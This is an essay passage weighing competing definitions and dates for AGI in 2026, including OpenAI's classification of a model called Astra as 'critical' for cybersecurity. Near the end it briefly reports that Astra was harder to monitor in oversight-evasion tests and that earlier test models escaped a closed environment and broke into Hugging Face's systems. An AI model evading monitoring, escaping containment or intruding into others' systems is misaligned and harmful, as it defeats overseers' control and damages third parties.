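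These objections don't undermine their practical advice. They predicted that a company declaring it had built AGI would not change what businesses or governments should do, and Huang's post was a small test of that prediction. Roytburg's headline was that the market "doesn't care". Investors' expectations can offer early evidence of large effects. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, and companies that expect explosive growth want to borrow and build, so both should push up inflation-adjusted interest rates. But investors can be wrong, and a market may also not react because investors already expected the news.

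### Arguing about the border

Some critics think AGI is too confused an idea for anyone to achieve. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call the term a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say that its definitions mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replies to those who call the concept of AGI incoherent by comparing AGI to a destination. Travellers always know which direction to go, but they disagree more about where a place's borders are as they get close to it. Two people driving from Edinburgh to London have no reason to argue about where London begins until they reach the suburbs. One may then say that it begins at the orbital motorway, and the other that they haven't arrived until they can see the Thames. Their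 disagreement is a sign that they are close, rather than evidence that London doesn't exist.

This is a good answer to the claim that a concept without exact borders is useless. It also explains why the arguments became much more heated in 2026, because there was no need to settle whether memory storage was essential to AGI when models could hardly write a paragraph.

But the comparison assumes everyone was going to the same place. Someone travelling from Edinburgh to Brighton could share a car for hundreds of miles before finding out that the driver was going to London. Gubrud wanted a machine that could replace people in factories and armies, while Goertzel wanted one with some understanding of itself. For years the same research brought both goals closer, because existing machines were so far from either.

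We can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by whether further progress resolves them. People who disagree only about London's border will agree once they reach Trafalgar Square, but the passenger who wanted Brighton won't. Bach wants a system that learns from far less data than a person does. If models keep improving mainly through more data and computing power, he and Agüera y Arcas will be no closer to agreement in ten years, however impressive the models are. If the models also become much more efficient, the two should eventually agree that AGI exists. It seems too early to say which will happen.

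### Deciding whether Astra could hack well-protected systems

OpenAI made another judgement about Astra without waiting for hindsight. It classified the model as "critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules about dangerous abilities and the precautions they call for. As Fried explains, a model reaches this threshold if it can potentially find unknown weaknesses in many well-protected computer systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance from a person. Astra is the first model OpenAI has put in this category. OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety testing, and limited the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

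OpenAI could do this without deciding whether Astra was intelligent. OpenAI's purpose was to prevent serious attacks, and that settled most of the questions that have no agreed answer for AGI. Astra's mathematics and its memory for yesterday's conversations mattered only if they helped it break into computers. The purpose also determined which mistake would be worse. Delaying a harmless model costs money, but releasing a dangerous one could let criminals into hospital and bank systems, so it made sense for OpenAI to act once it found that Astra *could* reach the threshold. Nobody can say in general whether it is worse to call a system AGI too early or too late, because that depends on the consequences.

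Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had recommended watching for specific dangers of this kind. The same approach works for other purposes. Bauschard argues that a system can undermine the assumptions behind schooling without satisfying every philosopher's definition of AGI. A teacher can give an essay question to a model to find out whether take-home essays still show what pupils have learned.

A threshold like OpenAI's has limits, however. "Well-protected" is vague and relative to the defenders. If companies use AI to repair their software, a model that can break into most systems this year may be able to break into few of them next year, without having changed. OpenAI also wrote the threshold and judged its own model by it, while standing to gain from an early release. It had the opposite incentive under its old contract with Microsoft, when it stood to gain from finding that a model *had* crossed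 a line.

A successful break-in shows that a model has such an ability, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers prompted it poorly. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. That makes it harder to judge how Astra will use its abilities, which is a separate question from what abilities it has.

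A model that falls below the critical threshold can still be dangerous. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechSpot attributes the breach to an earlier model, and OpenAI had not yet put any model in the critical category. Meeting the threshold also does not prove general intelligence, because a program that could only hack might meet it.

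### Would people agree afterwards?

Brockman's prediction assumes that people will later roughly agree on when AGI arrived, but by the autumn of 2026 several dates had already been proposed. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the economist Tyler Cowen had chosen o3, reasoning that you know AGI when you see it and that he had seen it in o3.

| First AGI | Proposed by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The first large language models | Agüera y Arcas | Mastering language opens up an unlimited range of tasks |
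| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | Cowen | He recognised it when he saw it |
| The best models by February 2026 | Chen and colleagues | They provide the kinds of evidence we accept in people |
| AI agents in March 2026 | Huang, at the time | An AI could run a billion-dollar company |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Brockman, and later Huang | Brockman stresses how well it operates a computer |
| None so far | Bach | Models need too much data and computing power |

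More evidence about what these systems could do might rule out some of the dates, but probably won't leave only one. If a system satisfied all these people in 2030, they would agree that AGI exists but could still disagree about when it arrived, because each would look for the first system that met their own standard. Agüera y Arcas would still date it years before Astra.

People might settle on a date anyway, to have one for textbooks and anniversaries. Astra has some advantages as a candidate, including a memorable launch slogan. But Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced model updates in the same week, and none of them has much reason to agree that a competitor built the first AGI. Brazilians and Americans still disagree about which aeroplane was first, even though less money is at stake. If people did choose Astra because OpenAI had welcomed them to the AGI era, Brockman's prediction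 would have been partly self-fulfilling, and we would learn nothing new about the model from their agreement.

Later agreement would be better evidence if it came from people who had nothing to gain and had started with different standards, and better still if they could name an ability that Astra had and earlier models lacked. Historians of AI may be able to check this more easily than historians of flight. The Wrights' machine never flew again after the wind wrecked it, but if OpenAI keeps Astra's files, researchers in 2040 could test the same model in ways nobody had thought of in 2026. They would also need the harness, since Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on it.
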